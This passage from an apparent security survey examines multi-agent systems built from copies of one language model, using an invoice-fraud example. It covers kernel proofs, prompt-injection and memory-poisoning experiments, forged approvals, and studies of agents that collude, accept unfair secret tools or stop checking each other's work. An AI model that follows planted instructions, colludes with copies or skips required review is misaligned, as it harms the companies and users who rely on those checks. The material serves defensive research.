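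Miller and Shapiro answered Boebert by putting a short program between the levels. Their "data diode" passes integers from the lower side to the upper side and carries no capabilities in either direction. Both sides have references to the diode, so an analyst looking only at the graph has to allow for it passing capabilities, but you can see from its few lines of code that it does not. Boebert later described his 1984 paper as "no more than an offhand remark".

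### Machine-checked proofs for seL4

seL4 is a microkernel, the small core of an operating system that manages memory, communication and access rights. Sewell, Winwood and colleagues, in *seL4 Enforces Integrity*, proved two properties of it. Integrity means that a running program can change only what a stated policy lets it change. Authority confinement means that the program's rights cannot grow beyond the policy. A proof-checking program verified the argument, which applies to the kernel's actual C code and took about ten person-months.

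The policy is a graph in which each component of the system has a label. If one component can send capabilities to another, the two must have the same label, so the analysis treats them as one. A component also cannot have complete control over another with a different label, because separating them would then be pointless.

The theorem does not cover components that need more authority than these conditions allow. In Sewell and colleagues' example, a manager program connects a terminal to one of two networks that must never exchange information. The manager has access to both, so engineers have to verify its behaviour separately.

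In *seL4*, Murray, Matichuk and colleagues added a secrecy proof covering all 8,830 lines of the kernel's C code. They assume that all software outside the kernel is malicious and "acting in concert" once the system has started, which fits colluding instances. The kernel divides the software into partitions, and information can flow between partitions only where the policy allows.

The guarantee applies only to a single-processor machine whose partitions take turns on a fixed schedule and cannot exchange capabilities. The proof covers storage channels but not timing channels. For instance, a partition can overrun its turn by making a system call just before the turn ends, and the delay could carry a signal. seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists further assumptions, including that the hardware works and that about 1,200 lines of startup code are correct. Devices that access memory directly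 must also be absent or well behaved.

Even with these proofs, B could still pay the outsider at A's request. If the policy lets A send messages to B and lets B change payment records, the policy allows the payment. The kernel guarantees only that A cannot change the records itself or obtain B's capability. And if both instances call the same model server, the proof does not cover that server, which could serve as a timing channel.

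### Assuming that every copy cooperates

None of these results is about language models, so applying them to copies of one model is an inference. Harrison and colleagues advised analysts to remove reliable subjects from the access matrix before testing whether a right can leak. Otherwise an owner who could give the right away, but never would, makes the system look unsafe. An analyst can judge each person's reliability separately, but A and B have the same weights, so a company that doubts A would refuse to take part in a fraud has little reason to consider B reliable.

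Requiring several conspirators also offers less protection when they are copies. A fraud that needs three employees is hard to arrange because any of them might refuse or report it. Three copies may all accept the same justification, so requiring three might be little safer than requiring one. Experiments are needed to measure how often copies collude.

The company should therefore assume that all the copies cooperate, and treat A and B as a single program with both sets of permissions, which can read an outsider's email and change payment records. The company can rule out only actions that need a right neither A nor B has or a channel that does not exist. Even if it removed every channel between them, B could still misuse its payment right on its own.

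This may be too pessimistic for ordinary deployments. To be useful, an orchestrator has to send requests to a more privileged subagent, and most of those requests are legitimate. The analysis also gives the same "maybe" whether copies collude in one run out of ten or one in a million. Miller and Shapiro argue more generally that assuming every program is hostile is safe, but has led researchers to declare things impossible that programmers had already built. In one of their examples, Alice gives Bob access to Carol through a forwarding program that she can switch off. The program's code shows that Alice can reliably withdraw Bob's access, but it looks as if she can't when only the graph is considered, because the forwarder might give Bob direct access to Carol.

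The objection works for the forwarder because the forwarder is short enough for someone to establish what it does with every message. Nobody can do that for a large language model. The company can still use the argument by assuming that A and B will do the worst they can and relying on short programs around them. One such program could let A send B only invoice numbers. A could still encode the outsider's account number in its choice of invoices, much as Lampson's service hid data in its bill, so the company would also need a program that checks B's payments.

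## Experiments with injected content, relayed messages and shared memory

In theory, instance A can get instance B to change a payment record using only text. Researchers have built small systems of agents to measure how often such attacks work. The attacker usually controls something one agent reads, such as a web page, and the attack succeeds if an agent with more permissions then does what the attacker wanted.

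### A search agent and a smart lock

Ji, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems*, demonstrated the attack with two household agents. A user installs a third-party web browser whose agent can search Google but has no tool for the door locks. Another agent, already on the system, can unlock the front door.

In the first version, the attacker wrote the search agent. Its system prompt, which the user cannot see, instructs it to ask the lock agent to open the front door before it searches for anything. The agents run on AIOS-AutoGen, a framework that sends each agent's messages to all the others. When the user asks for a search, the search agent broadcasts a request to unlock the door, with no forged approval or stated reason, and the lock agent unlocks it.

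In the second version, the search agent is honest and the attacker controls only some of the content it retrieves. The attacker uses that content to instruct the search agent to make the same request, and so no longer has to get any software onto the user's machine. Ji and colleagues also carried out the attacks on standard AutoGen and on AIOS-MetaGPT, where each message goes to one recipient, so the attacks do not require broadcasting.

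As at Tymshare, the permissions were what the owner intended. Ji and colleagues present the attack as a case study because they knew of no large benchmark for such attacks. They do not give the models behind the two agents, the number of trials or a success rate. The demonstration therefore proves that the attack is possible, but it can't tell us how reliable it is or whether two copies of one model would be easier to attack. (Their own defence, SEAgent, blocks the unlocking with a fixed policy.)

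### The same command from a user, a document and another agent

Lupinacci, Pironti and colleagues (2025), in *The Dark Side of LLMs*, did measure success, on 18 models released between late 2024 and July 2025. They delivered the same malicious command by three routes:

- A user sent it directly to an agent that could run commands on a computer.
- An agent that could both search documents and run commands found it in a document, hidden as tiny white text on a white background.
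- An agent that could search documents but not run commands found it in a document and passed it to a second agent that could run commands.

An attack counted as successful if malware started on a test machine and connected back to the attacker's machine. Of the 18 models, 17 ran the malware when the instruction came from a user, 15 when it came from a document and all 18 when it came from another agent. Lupinacci and colleagues conclude that models trust other agents more than they trust people, and that safety training mostly covers conversations with humans.

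The headline figures are coarse, however, because a model counted as vulnerable if it ran the malware even once across six wordings of the attack, each tried up to three times. The detailed results record which wordings worked, and the table counts these for ten of the models and for all 18 together.

| Model | From a user | From a document | From another agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 | 0 of 6 | 0 of 6 | 4 of 6 |
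| Claude 4 Sonnet | 1 of 6 | 1 of 6 | 4 of 6 |
| Claude 4 Opus | 2 of 6 | 1 of 6 | 5 of 6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3 of 6 | 0 of 6 | 5 of 6 |
| GPT-4.1 | 4 of 6 | 3 of 6 | 5 of 6 |
| GPT-4o | 4 of 6 | 3 of 6 | 4 of 6 |
| Magistral Medium | 4 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 4 of 6 |
| Devstral | 6 of 6 | 1 of 6 | 5 of 6 |
| Llama 3.3 | 6 of 6 | 0 of 6 | 5 of 6 |
| Qwen3 14B | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 5 of 6 |
| All 18 models | 80 of 108 | 63 of 108 | 88 of 108 |

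Counted this way, the attack succeeded about 74% of the time when it came from a user, 58% when it came from a document and 81% when it came from another agent. Six models accepted more wordings from an agent than from a user, five accepted fewer, and seven accepted the same number. This is much weaker evidence that models generally trust other agents. Most of the increase came from the first four models in the table, which also resisted attacks from users best.

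The comparison between documents and agents matters more for A and B, because in both the attacker controls only a document. A company might move the command tool from the agent that reads documents to a second agent to make the system safer. In this experiment, that change raised the attack's success rate from 58% to 81%.

Part of the reason may be that the first agent passed on only the bare command, leaving out the hidden text's many warning signs, such as urgent demands, letters replaced by numbers, and orders to ignore prior knowledge. The second agent's system prompt also told it that other agents would call on it to complete operations. Lupinacci and colleagues believe their design isolates trust between agents, but the sender, the wording and the receiver's role all changed at once. They do not state whether the two agents ran the same model.

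Some attacks succeeded without deceiving the model. When a user gave the command, five of the models ran the malware after identifying it as malicious. Those cases fit the definition of knowing cooperation better than that of a confused deputy, although they involved a person and a single agent.

Lupinacci and colleagues also tested GPT-4.1, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash with only one tool, which checks whether a machine responds on the network. A user or a document could still get all three models to run the malware by attaching the malicious command to the machine's address. With two agents, the attack failed on all three because the second agent extracted the address and dropped the rest. They then tried a file-search program that can run other programs, and the attack worked again on all three models, even through a second agent. Restricting the second agent to one tool helped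 only when that tool could not do what the attacker wanted.

### Other measurements of relayed requests

*Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code* (2025) tests an attack in which a system of agents visits a web page containing instructions to download and run a script that gives the attacker remote control of the computer. The attack succeeded in 45% to 64% of trials, depending on which component ran the code, with ten trials for each combination of settings. OpenAI's models mostly refused direct requests for such remote access. Google's Gemini models accounted for 61 of the 67 direct requests that succeeded.

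The paper lists one model for each combination, which suggests that the agents within a system shared it. A request relayed through copies can therefore get a result that a direct request to the same model does not. As with Lupinacci and colleagues, though, the relayed and direct requests also differed in wording and apparent task.

*Beyond Single-Model Injection* (2026) reports lower rates of 31% for attacks through messages between agents and 28% for attacks through the orchestrator. The orchestrator attacks did the most damage when they worked, because a compromised orchestrator directs every other agent. In one of the four message attacks, which needs no persuasive request, an agent sends replies so long that they push the receiver's standing instructions out of its context. The receiver may then no longer have the rule that would have stopped it. The study gives one rate for each category,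 so its figures don't separate agents that shared a model from those that didn't.

How firmly a sender states a claim also affects whether a model accepts it. *Assertion-Conditioned Compliance* (2025) tested single agents on misleading claims from users and tool outputs. One of the smaller models went along with a user's claim in 36.5% of 197 cases when the user sounded confident and in 29.4% when the user hedged. The study did not test claims made by another agent. If the effect also occurs between agents, A could make false bank details more convincing to B by omitting a "reportedly" that was in the email.

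### When permissions follow the user

One way to fix a confused deputy is to have it act with the requester's permissions instead of its own. *OMNI-LEAK* (2026) examines this approach in an orchestrator that directs a database agent and an agent that sends emails. The database agent can read private records only if the current user has the right to see them. An attacker without that right can't get the records by asking for them, however clever the prompt, because the database agent can't retrieve them or even find out that they exist.

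The attacker plants instructions in data that the database agent will read later. When a user with access to the private records asks a question, the database agent runs with that user's permissions and reads the planted text along with the records. The orchestrator can then pass the instructions to the email agent, which can send the records to the attacker. This attack does not require the agents to share a model.

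The access check works correctly here, because the person making the request has the right to the records. But it doesn't cover who wrote the text that the agents follow. In the payment example, a finance manager's routine request could still trigger a planted instruction, even if B could act only with the permissions of whoever asked.

### Self-spreading prompts

In 2024 Lee and Tiwari showed that a planted prompt could copy itself from agent to agent by instructing each one to include the prompt in its messages. Lupinacci and colleagues note that more powerful models carried out this attack more effectively, and that labels marking model-generated text were not enough to stop it.

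*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) describes an experiment in which an altered image given to one agent spread to more than a million others. According to the survey, the attackers in such experiments never needed access to the channels between agents, because each compromised agent passed the attack on through its normal messages. Its account of the image experiment does not mention whether the agents shared a model.

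Later attacks also spread through stored files. *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (2026) lists memory that a harness loads automatically as one carrier, because an agent that has recovered from an attack can read the same instructions again when it next starts. Its experiments used controlled test systems with anonymised frameworks, so they do not show how far such instructions would spread among deployed agents.

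### How a note outlives its session and loses its source

B receives a message while A is still running, but it may read a note in shared memory after A's session has ended. By then, A's context is gone, including the false email about Acme and any sign that the new bank details came from outside, and B has only the note.

*MemoryDojo* (2026), a benchmark for these attacks, writes the process down formally. Let M(t) be the contents of memory after session t, with M(0) empty, and let x(t) be the task in session t. The session begins by retrieving

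c(t) = ρ(M(t − 1), x(t)),

where ρ is whatever method the system uses to pick out relevant memories. The attacker alters something the agent reads in one early session. The agent's normal record-keeping puts the altered content into M, and ρ brings it back when a later task seems to call for it. The attacker never touches the system prompt, the users' requests, the memory software or any later tool result.

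Many systems retrieve memories by topic. *SMSR* (2026) describes the usual method, in which software converts the request and each stored entry into lists of numbers and fetches the entries with lists most similar to the request's. It then places them in the model's context as facts or as examples to follow. This method will find a note about Acme's bank account when B has to pay Acme, but the note's topic is not evidence that it is reliable.

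Siu and colleagues use their permission graph R to describe the danger of poisoned memory. In their example, an agent reads a malicious document and stores a statement that Alice temporarily has administrator rights to every database. When Alice later asks for data, the agent retrieves the statement. R still contains no edge from Alice to the database, but the agent acts as if one existed.

*SAFE-Mem* (2026) defines the attacker's goal as making "a memory carry authority its source never held". Under this definition, a security failure occurs when an agent later relies on a memory as a decision, preference or permission that never came from anyone entitled to give it. Storing or reporting what an email says is not a failure. For example, B could safely read a note saying that an outside email claims Acme has changed banks, but a note that gives only the new account number is dangerous because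 B can't tell it from one dictated by the finance team.

Shared memory also lets one user influence what an assistant tells another. *MemPoison* (2026) considers workplace assistants that continuously summarise a group chat into a common store. Any member, or anyone who takes over a member's account, can plant a message that affects the assistant's answers to everyone else. In medicine, some systems summarise conversations with patients into records that several care providers later use.

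Ordinary tests can miss these failures because, as Siu and colleagues point out, benchmarks usually clear an agent's memory between tasks. In their example, a programming agent sees an administrator's credential while debugging and reuses it four days later for an unrelated job in the live system. If a benchmark clears the agent's memory between those two tasks, the reuse never happens.

### How often planted notes work

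A memory attack works only if the system stores the malicious note, a later session retrieves it, and the model acts on it. An attack can succeed often at one of these stages and rarely at another, and studies do not always report results for the same stage.

The best-known attack, MINJA, dates from 2025. The attacker can only send the agent ordinary queries and has no direct access to its memory. *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (2026) reports that in the original tests, MINJA got its notes stored over 95% of the time and produced the attacker's result over 70% of the time on most datasets, though largely under idealised conditions. Filters for harmful text did not stop the attack, apparently because the planted reasoning was plausible and looked harmless in context. *SMSR* cites a storage rate of about 98% for MINJA when users share an agent.

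*InjecMEM* (2026) limits the attacker to a single interaction. It reports retrieval rates of up to 35.4% and attack success rates of up to 76.6% on the memory system MemoryOS. If the second figure counts only cases where the system retrieved the planted note, at most about 27% of attempts succeeded overall. The planted notes kept working as the system added harmless ones, and they had little effect on questions about other topics.

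A poisoned note is much more likely to affect a later task if the two are related. In *Hidden in Memory* (2026), the system retrieved poisoned notes for 90% to 95% of related requests but only 3% to 8% of unrelated ones. The rate at which models used the notes ranged from 42% for GPT-5.4 to 85% for DeepSeek-v4 on related requests, and was at most 6% on unrelated ones. These figures are for notes that changed how a model answered, and notes that required the agent to take an action were less effective. An attacker who wants to redirect Acme's payments would therefore do best with a note about Acme, but the rates for answers may not apply to payments.

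The harness also matters. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) compared two agents with persistent memory, OpenClaw and Hermes. Once an attacker had planted a note in memory, every type of attack influenced some later sessions on both agents without further action by the attacker. Hermes was considerably more vulnerable. It writes to memory more freely and copies its memory into the system prompt at the start of each session, much as Claude Code does with a helper's notes. A planted sentence therefore becomes one of the agent's standing instructions even if it is unrelated to the request.

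Ji and colleagues' results also suggest that whether an agent follows malicious instructions depends on the channel that delivers them. They took instructions from a benchmark that plants them in tool outputs and delivered them through a retrieval database instead, which they regard as essentially the same as an agent's memory. An agent without defences followed 7% of the instructions meant to cause financial harm when they came from a tool, and 50% when they came from the database. For physical harm, the rate rose from 22% to 80%. The experiment involved a single agent, and the retrieved text may have differed from tool output in its place or format in the prompt. Still, the gap is a reason not to apply results about injected emails to memory without testing.

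Some malicious notes contain nothing a filter would detect. Another 2026 paper with the short title *MemPoison* divides attacks into three levels and lists messages between agents as one way to deliver them. At the first level, the attacker plants one openly harmful note. At the second, the attacker splits the harmful content across several plausible notes, and it takes effect only when the agent retrieves them together. At the third, the notes appear neutral until a particular situation arises. In a second-level attack, A could write several notes that would each pass inspection, and B would be the first to read them together.

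The session that writes a note and the session that reads it are separate instances, although most of these studies describe them as a single agent with a memory. Unless someone changes the model in between, the two instances are copies, so the memory studies mostly test whether one copy can mislead another. They match the payment example only partly, because the two sessions normally have the same permissions.

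### A reviewer, a signed token and a policy check

Safin and colleagues gave different permissions to different parts of one system and measured whether a reviewer failed and whether the failure caused harm. In their four-part pipeline, a Supervisor passes each task along in a fixed order, a Researcher retrieves and summarises documents, a Validator approves or rejects the proposed action, and an Executor carries out approved actions on a database. The database contains the headers of 1,000 real emails from Enron.

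The Researcher and the Validator both run the 31-billion-parameter version of Gemma 4. Neither the Supervisor nor the Executor makes model calls. The researchers wrote 60 tasks, 24 of them unsafe, and ran each with three random seeds, for 180 trials in each main condition.

#### The forged approval

In the first attack, the Researcher retrieves a document that claims another party has already approved the task. The document includes a confidence score and an account of where the approval came from. The Validator reads the Researcher's summary without any information about the source. This closely resembles the message from A to B, with the sender and receiver both copies of one model.

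Safin and colleagues found that the attack failed to get unsafe actions approved. The Validator rejected all 72 unsafe tasks, even with no further checks behind it. But the attack also made it reject 59.3% of the safe tasks, so the attacker could still disrupt the company's work.

With authorisation checks on, the rejection rate for safe tasks was 49.1%. The checks cannot have caused the improvement, because they apply only after the Validator has approved something. The rate varied widely between seeds, with a 95% confidence interval from 28.1% to 70.0%.

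The forged approval was conspicuous, and Safin and colleagues expect that a subtler one might succeed. The result is still a counterexample to the idea that a reviewer will accept whatever a copy of itself passes on.

#### The compromised reviewer

In the second attack, called memory poisoning, the researchers replaced the Validator with a scripted routine that writes a forged approval into the data that all four parts share. The routine never calls the model, so it bypassed the review in every trial by design. The attack therefore doesn't test whether a poisoned note can persuade a model.

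The experiment tests what happens after a reviewer fails. It applies equally to deception and collusion, because the Executor receives the same forged approval in both cases. The Executor carried out all the unsafe actions when there were no further checks, and none of them when two checks were in place.

One check is a cryptographically signed token that is valid for a single use on a particular task and set of resources. The other is an independent policy check, which determines whether the rules permit the proposed action.

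An attacker who can forge an approval but does not have the signing key should fail at the token. A stronger attacker has the key and can produce a valid token for anything. Safin and colleagues describe attackers of increasing strength, but their results are for the strongest one, and they leave weaker attackers to future work. To find out which check was responsible for stopping this attacker, they tested all four combinations:

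| Checks in force | Unsafe actions carried out |
|---|---|
| Neither | 100% |
| Signed token only | 100% |
| Policy check only | 0% |
| Both | 0% |

This comparison used one seed, with 60 tasks in each condition. The token made no difference because the compromised Validator could sign its own forged approval. As Safin and colleagues put it, "a signature authorizes provenance, not permission". The signature proves only that someone with the key produced the token, which is the same weakness that password capabilities have.

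The policy check held because it never reads the documents or the Validator's reasoning, so an attacker cannot use either to sway its decision. But the first version of the policy copied the labels that the researchers used to score the trials, so the 0% result showed only that the Executor enforced the policy it had. The researchers repeated the test with a handwritten list of permitted actions and resources that did not use the labels. The result was again 0%, and the list agreed with the labels on all 60 tasks. The same group wrote both the tasks and the list, which may have made agreement easier.

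A company would find it harder to write such a list for B. The handwritten policy checks only the action and the resources it affects. If it allows B to change suppliers' bank details, it will also let B replace them with the outsider's, unless it requires a confirmation that neither A nor B can write.

#### A copy that filters the summary

Safin and colleagues also tried to stop the Validator from rejecting so many safe tasks. They added an Observer, another call to the same Gemma model, between the Researcher and the Validator. The Observer removes claims that someone has already approved the task or that further review is unnecessary, but it cannot approve or block anything.

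The Observer reduced the share of safe tasks that were rejected from 49.1% to 7.4%. It also led the Validator to approve three of the 72 unsafe tasks (4.2%), up from none, but the policy check stopped all three. According to the researchers, the obvious forgery had made the Validator suspicious of everything, and once it was gone, the Validator judged the tasks themselves and made a few mistakes.

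In a separate test on 120 matched cases, the Observer identified every planted claim and removed nothing from the clean documents. In the full pipeline, where it worked from the Researcher's live summaries, it caught 97.2%. Safin and colleagues attribute the perfect score to how explicit the forged approvals were and warn against expecting the same from an attacker who adapts.

### Testing whether shared weights matter

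Few of these studies vary whether the agents share a model, and none of the results above isolates the effect of sharing one. Safin and colleagues used one model throughout and plan to try mixed systems. Comparing their pipeline with one in which the Validator runs a different model would not isolate the effect either, because the second model might be better at spotting forgeries.

A fair test needs two models, X and Y, in all four arrangements. Write XY for the success rate when X runs A and Y runs B, and so on. The effect of sharing a model is then

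(XX + YY)/2 − (XY + YX)/2.

Suppose B does what the attacker wants 40% of the time when it runs X and 20% when it runs Y, whichever model sends the message. The formula gives zero, because it makes no difference whether B and the sender run the same model. Comparing only XX with XY gives a difference of 20 percentage points, which could be mistaken for evidence that copies trust each other.

The planted text should also be the same in every arrangement. If A rewrites it, X and Y may produce different messages, and the result will reflect both how well each model passes on an attack and how readily B accepts it. Researchers could separate these effects by running the test once with A's own messages and once with fixed messages.

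Scripted attacks would be a weakness even in a well-balanced test. Most of the researchers chose their wordings in advance, but a real attacker could practise on another copy of the model first. If sharing a model helps attackers mainly by allowing this practice, a test with fixed wordings could find no effect. The test systems are also small, often with two to four agents and a few dozen tasks. In a company with hundreds of instances, an attack that fails 99% of the time may still reach an instance that can make payments.

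## Experiments on trust and collusion between copies

If instances A and B share a model, B might respond differently to A for two reasons. B might trust A more if it is told that A is the same model. Even if B has no information about A, it might be easier to persuade because A writes and reasons much as B does. Most of the research on trust concerns the first possibility, and it labels the other party as the same model instead of using actual copies.

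### Trust in peers from the same group

In *LLMs Trust Their Own*, Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026) tested whether a model is more likely to adopt a wrong answer when its own group gives it. They used 12 open-weight models with 3 to 72 billion parameters and nine multiple-choice tasks, including school science, logical deduction and a text version of a line-length comparison. Each model first answered a question alone, and only the questions it got right counted. It then saw the question again in a fresh context, along with the same wrong answer from seven other participants. The conformity rate is the share of trials in which the model gave up its correct answer for theirs.

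The researchers wrote the seven peer answers in advance, without using other models, and changed only the labels. One sentence in the system prompt stated the model's group, and a group name appeared beside each peer's answer. The pairs of groups were Blue and Green, AI and human, or the model's own family (Llama, Gemma or Qwen) and GPT models.

| Groups | Peers without labels | All seven peers from the model's own group | All seven peers from the other group |
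|---|---|---|---|
| Blue and Green | 13.3% | 16.4% | 4.2% |
| AI and human | 13.3% | 17.4% | 11.8% |
| Own family and GPT | 13.3% | 16.4% | 6.9% |
| Average | 13.3% | 16.7% | 7.6% |

The own-family result comes closest to the case of A and B. The rise in conformity from 13.3% to 16.4% was not statistically significant (p = 0.086), although 10 of the 12 models showed it. Much of the noise came from one small model, Llama-3.2-3B, which conformed 40.8% of the time without labels and less often with any label. Without it, the rise was 4.4 points and clearly significant. Dropping a model after seeing the results calls for caution, but this one was an extreme outlier, since no other model exceeded 16.9% without labels. The labels did more to make models discount outsiders than to make them trust their own family. Conformity dropped to 6.9% when the peers were GPT models, and that drop was significant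 even with all 12 models included.

The family label also had almost exactly the same effect as being in Group Blue, about 3.1 points in each case. This suggests that the models were responding to a group name, not to anything special about a related model. Models in the same family are also much less closely related than copies, since a Llama with 3 billion parameters and one with 70 billion have different weights.

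Step-by-step reasoning removed most of these effects. When the prompt asked for an explanation before the answer, conformity with unlabelled peers fell to 6.7%. It was 8.1% with peers labelled as the model's own family and 4.7% with peers labelled as GPT models, and neither rate differed significantly from the unlabelled one. Agents that make payments usually reason before they act, though Soffer and colleagues point out that companies often limit or skip reasoning to save money.

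In another version, one of the seven peers gave the right answer. A single dissenter makes people far less likely to follow a wrong majority, but it didn't help these models. When the majority came from the model's own family and the dissenter was a GPT model, conformity rose from 16.4% to 21.6%. With reasoning, conformity was 8.4%, about the same as without a dissenter. A company that adds a different model as a safeguard might therefore do better not to tell B which model gave each opinion.

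Claims of trustworthiness had a stronger effect than group names. In one test, the prompt described both the model and its peers as trained or audited for safety, and conformity rose to 23.5%. The models could not check the claim. Based on these figures, an attacker who controls A's message would gain more by writing that A has passed a safety audit than by writing that A and B are the same model.

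### Preference for a model's own writing

B might not need a label if it can recognise its own style in A's message. Soffer and colleagues could not test this because their peers' answers were single letters, but they cite three studies of how models respond to model-written text. Laurito and others (2025) found that language models favour text written by language models over text written by people. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) found that models used as evaluators recognise and favour their own output. Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026) reported that models learn to distinguish their own text from other models' text during the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant.

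If this preference extends to requests, a false claim could become more persuasive when A summarises it, because A's summary, unlike the outsider's email, reads like something B might have written. However, these studies did not ask the models to use a permission on anyone's behalf, and a model that prefers one text to another would not necessarily change a payment record because of it.

### Why agents favour their group

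Chen (2026), in *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group*, separated the effect of a group's name from the effect of what its members do. Chen put eight agents in two groups with arbitrary names, such as Blue and Gold. In each of ten rounds, every agent divided ten points between a member of its own group and a member of the other, and kept a log of what it gave and received. Chen then gave each agent a series of single decisions, with or without the log and with or without the group names, and measured favouritism as the points given to its own group minus the points given to the other.

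In the version that earlier studies used, an agent had to give away all ten points. Group names alone then produced 6.2 points of favouritism on GPT-4.1 mini, and the log added only 0.4. When Chen let agents keep points, the effect of the names fell to 1.8 points and the effect of the log rose to 3.8. Across the twelve OpenAI models with a large name effect, the median name effect fell from about 6 points to about 2.

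The log influenced agents by showing them how their group behaved. When Chen replaced it with a scripted log in which everybody shared equally, favouritism almost disappeared. When the script showed members of an agent's own group favouring the other group, the agent did too. This happened with all fifteen OpenAI models. The newest models showed little favouritism after ordinary play. GPT-6 Astra split its points evenly in 590 of 592 replies, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 behaved similarly. But Astra responded strongly to a scripted log in which each group favoured itself.

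Chen reports results for each society under a single model, so the agents on both sides were presumably copies. If so, sharing weights did not stop them from favouring some copies over others. The agents had no information about which model their peers ran, and their peers' observed behaviour influenced them more than a name did. In the payment example, this suggests that a log showing B's approval of A's last fifty requests is more dangerous than a note that A and B are the same model.

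### Why a quiz answer is weak evidence about a payment

When seven peers agree on a quiz answer, that is some evidence that the answer is correct, and a model that is unsure may be right to listen to them. A request to change Acme's bank details also raises the question of whether A is entitled to have them changed, so B can believe everything A writes about Acme and still refuse because A lacks that right. The models in the quiz had to pick a letter and couldn't refuse, look anything up or ask a person.

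A wrong quiz answer also has no consequences. Chen's agents relied much less on group names once they lost points for being generous, and B might be more careful with a payment than with a quiz, though the company would lose the money, not B. The quiz also applied unusually strong pressure, since B would normally receive one message from A, not seven identical ones.

Other differences could make B easier to mislead than the quiz suggests. Soffer and colleagues found that models conformed most on the tasks they found hardest. B cannot work out Acme's account number by reasoning, so it has no answer of its own to weigh against A's. A can also supply a convincing story about a change of bank, whereas the quiz peers gave no reasons for their answers.

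Safin and colleagues' experiment was closer to the payment example. Their reviewer rejected every unsafe task, even when a copy relayed forged approvals, but they had no mixed pairs to compare it with.

### A private channel between two agents

These experiments all test whether a model will believe its peers. Cases where B cooperates knowingly are different, because B already has the information it needs to refuse.

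*COLOSSEUM* (Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) looked for collusion in teams that were supposed to cooperate. In one task, agents divide software tickets among engineers with different skills, and the whole team shares one score. The researchers gave two of the agents a private channel but did not hint that they should use it against the others. They tested 19 models on the same ten random set-ups with and without the channel. Most teams ran a single model, so the two agents were usually copies.

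They measured collusion in two ways. First, another model, GPT-5.4, rated the messages for collusion from 0 to 5. The second measure, the pair's advantage, used only the agents' actions. It is the average regret of the other agents minus the average regret of the pair. An agent's regret is the number of points it missed by not taking the best action available to it, given what everyone else did.

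The private channel raised the rating of the messages by an average of 0.51 points (95% confidence interval 0.35 to 0.71). It raised the pair's advantage by 0.31, but the interval ran from −0.52 to 1.19, so there was no reliable gain. The advantage rose for 11 of the 19 models, about what chance would produce. Nakamura and colleagues call this gap between talk and action "collusion on paper". They found a significant gain for GPT-4.1 mini after expanding its test to 50 set-ups, but they had chosen that model because its first result was high.

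Some of the agents' messages look like ordinary teamwork. In the paper's example of unprompted collusion, one agent tells its partner which task it is taking, suggests another that would suit the partner, and proposes that they avoid duplicates. A private channel also gives the pair more room to coordinate, and the researchers say they cannot fully separate the effect of secrecy from that of extra communication.

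In another experiment, set in a simulated hospital, the researchers instructed some agents to secretly favour their own coalition. Coalitions that included the agent in charge of supplies had a regret of 0.02 to 0.08 on a normalised scale. Coalitions made up only of departments had a regret of 0.2 to 0.32, because they had fewer useful actions. As in the take-grant analysis of conspiracy, the outcome depended on which rights the conspirators held between them.

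The researchers studied what pairs of copies do with a private channel and left mixed teams to future work, so their results don't show whether two different models would do the same.

### Accepting an unfair secret tool

Agents also cooperate knowingly with partners that are not copies. Zeng and Rudzicz (2026), in *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents*, used two four-player games: Liar's Bar, a bluffing card game, and Cleanup, in which players collect apples but also have to keep a shared river clean. The researchers offered one player a secret tool, either a private channel or a set of strategic hints, to share with a partner of its choice. The offer stated that the tool was unfair to the other players, and the tool worked only if the chosen partner also agreed. The possible partners all ran different models from the player that received the offer.

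Ten of the twelve models accepted both tools at least 98% of the time. GPT-4.1 often accepted the tool knowingly, acknowledging in its explanation that the tool was unfair.

Qwen2.5-72B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused every time. But when the researchers described the same tools neutrally, without saying they were unfair, Claude accepted the private channel in every trial and the hints in 49%. Qwen accepted the channel in 58% of trials and the hints in 90%. Wording could also reduce acceptance. When the offer raised ethical concerns, none of the eight larger models accepted either tool more than 16% of the time. If B behaves similarly, it may refuse a request that openly breaks a rule but accept the same request when it is worded neutrally.

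Four small models then played with the tools. In Liar's Bar, partners with a private channel challenged 30.7% of the claims they could have, down from 97.6%, and their average score rose from 10.3 to 31.8 points per game. About 74% of their messages contained an agreement not to challenge each other.

These agents had strong reasons to accept, because the prompts told them to maximise their points and the offer looked authorised, coming from the game's designer. Without the instruction to maximise points, GPT-4.1's acceptance of the hints fell from 100% to 14%, though it still always accepted the channel. Unlike in the payment example, the partners gained the tool together, so neither had to use an existing permission for an agent that lacked it.

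### Two copies that stop checking each other's work

Review is a common way to keep one agent from acting on another's mistakes. Shi, Zhang and Yang (2026) built an experiment in which review breaks down over time. Luo, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *PROVE*, used this experiment to study why the breakdown happens and to prevent it through training. Their two agents shared the weights of Qwen3.6-27B.

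In each of ten episodes, both agents use tools to complete a task, such as checking whether a piece of code has a bug. Each then accepts or rejects the other's work. The rule is to accept only after receiving the complete log of the other agent's tool calls. But a typical log has 3,000 to 17,000 characters, and an agent can send only about 1,000, so the agents can follow the rule only by rejecting everything. The researchers count an episode as collusive if both agents accept.

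The feedback rewards breaking the rule. An agent earns 10 points if its verdict matches whether the other agent's work was actually correct. If the work is correct with probability p, then on average

- accepting earns 10p, and
- rejecting earns 10(1 − p).

Accepting without the log therefore earns more points on average than rejecting whenever p is above one half. These agents got about 87% of their tasks right, so accepting earned an average of 8.7 points and rejecting earned 1.3.

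A penalty for accepting bad work would have to be very large to change this. Suppose a right verdict earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 1, and accepting faulty work loses another λ. Accepting without the log still pays more as long as

λ < (4p − 2)/(1 − p).

With p = 0.87, the penalty must exceed roughly 11, and it must grow as the agents get better at their tasks. A reviewer therefore has the strongest incentive to stop checking when its partner is usually right.

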